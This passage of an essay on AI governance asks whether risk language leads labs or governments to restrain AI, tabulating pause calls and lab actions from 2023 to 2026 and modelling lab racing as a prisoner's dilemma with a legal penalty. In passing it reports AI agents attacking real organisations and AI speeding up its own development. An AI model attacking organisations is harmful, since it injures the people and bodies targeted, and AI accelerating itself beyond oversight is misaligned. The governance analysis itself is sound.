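No study appears to have isolated the effect of vocabulary on whether companies or governments restrain AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) come closest in *The Stories We Govern By*, which compares a manifesto warning of extinction, one celebrating faster technological development, and one about present harms such as surveillance and bias. They argue that each narrows the choices people consider, but they did not test how legislators responded. They read the extinction manifesto, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as calling for an international response that would halt or strictly regulate AI, so at least one kind of risk narrative presents halting AI as an option.

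The calls since 2023 are too few, and differ in too many ways, to replace such a study.

| Call or action | Main language | What people asked for or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Risk, including loss of control | A halt of at least six months | No leading laboratory announced one |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Risk and competitive pressure | Tools for slowing down later | Amodei's more detailed plan in September |
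| OpenAI, July and September 2026 | Risk and safeguards | Paused training | Training resumed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Risk, control and threat | Slower progress and outside evaluators | Anthropic admitted evaluators |
| Draft bill, October 2026 | Catastrophic risk, with an emergency test | Court orders against imminent danger | A backlash and a promise to revise |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk | Power to block training | No law yet |
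| Burnham, November 2026 | Control | International guardrails | Not yet known |

Risk language appears alongside both the longest halt anyone requested and the weakest power to intervene. The timing of events fits the outcomes better than the use of risk language does. Companies slowed down after AI agents had attacked real organisations and AI had begun to speed up its own development, neither of which was true in 2023.

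Competition also explains a good deal. Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing although all would prefer to slow down together. With invented scores for one company, where higher is better:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. If both companies reason this way, each ends up with 2 points instead of 3.

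Competition does not always prevent restraint. OpenAI paused alone, and Anthropic postponed its next model without a matching promise from rivals. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety work and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Parekh reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic can reverse them. Companies have shown that they will accept a modest disadvantage alone, but this does not show that they would accept a long halt.

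A law could change the scores by imposing an enforceable penalty of 2 points for racing. If its rival slowed, a company would then get 4 − 2 = 2 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival raced, the company would get 2 − 2 = 0 by racing and 1 by slowing. Slowing would be the better choice in both cases. Vocabulary might still matter, because legislators have to be persuaded to enact the penalty, and a law that allowed it only when catastrophe was imminent would leave the race unchanged until then.
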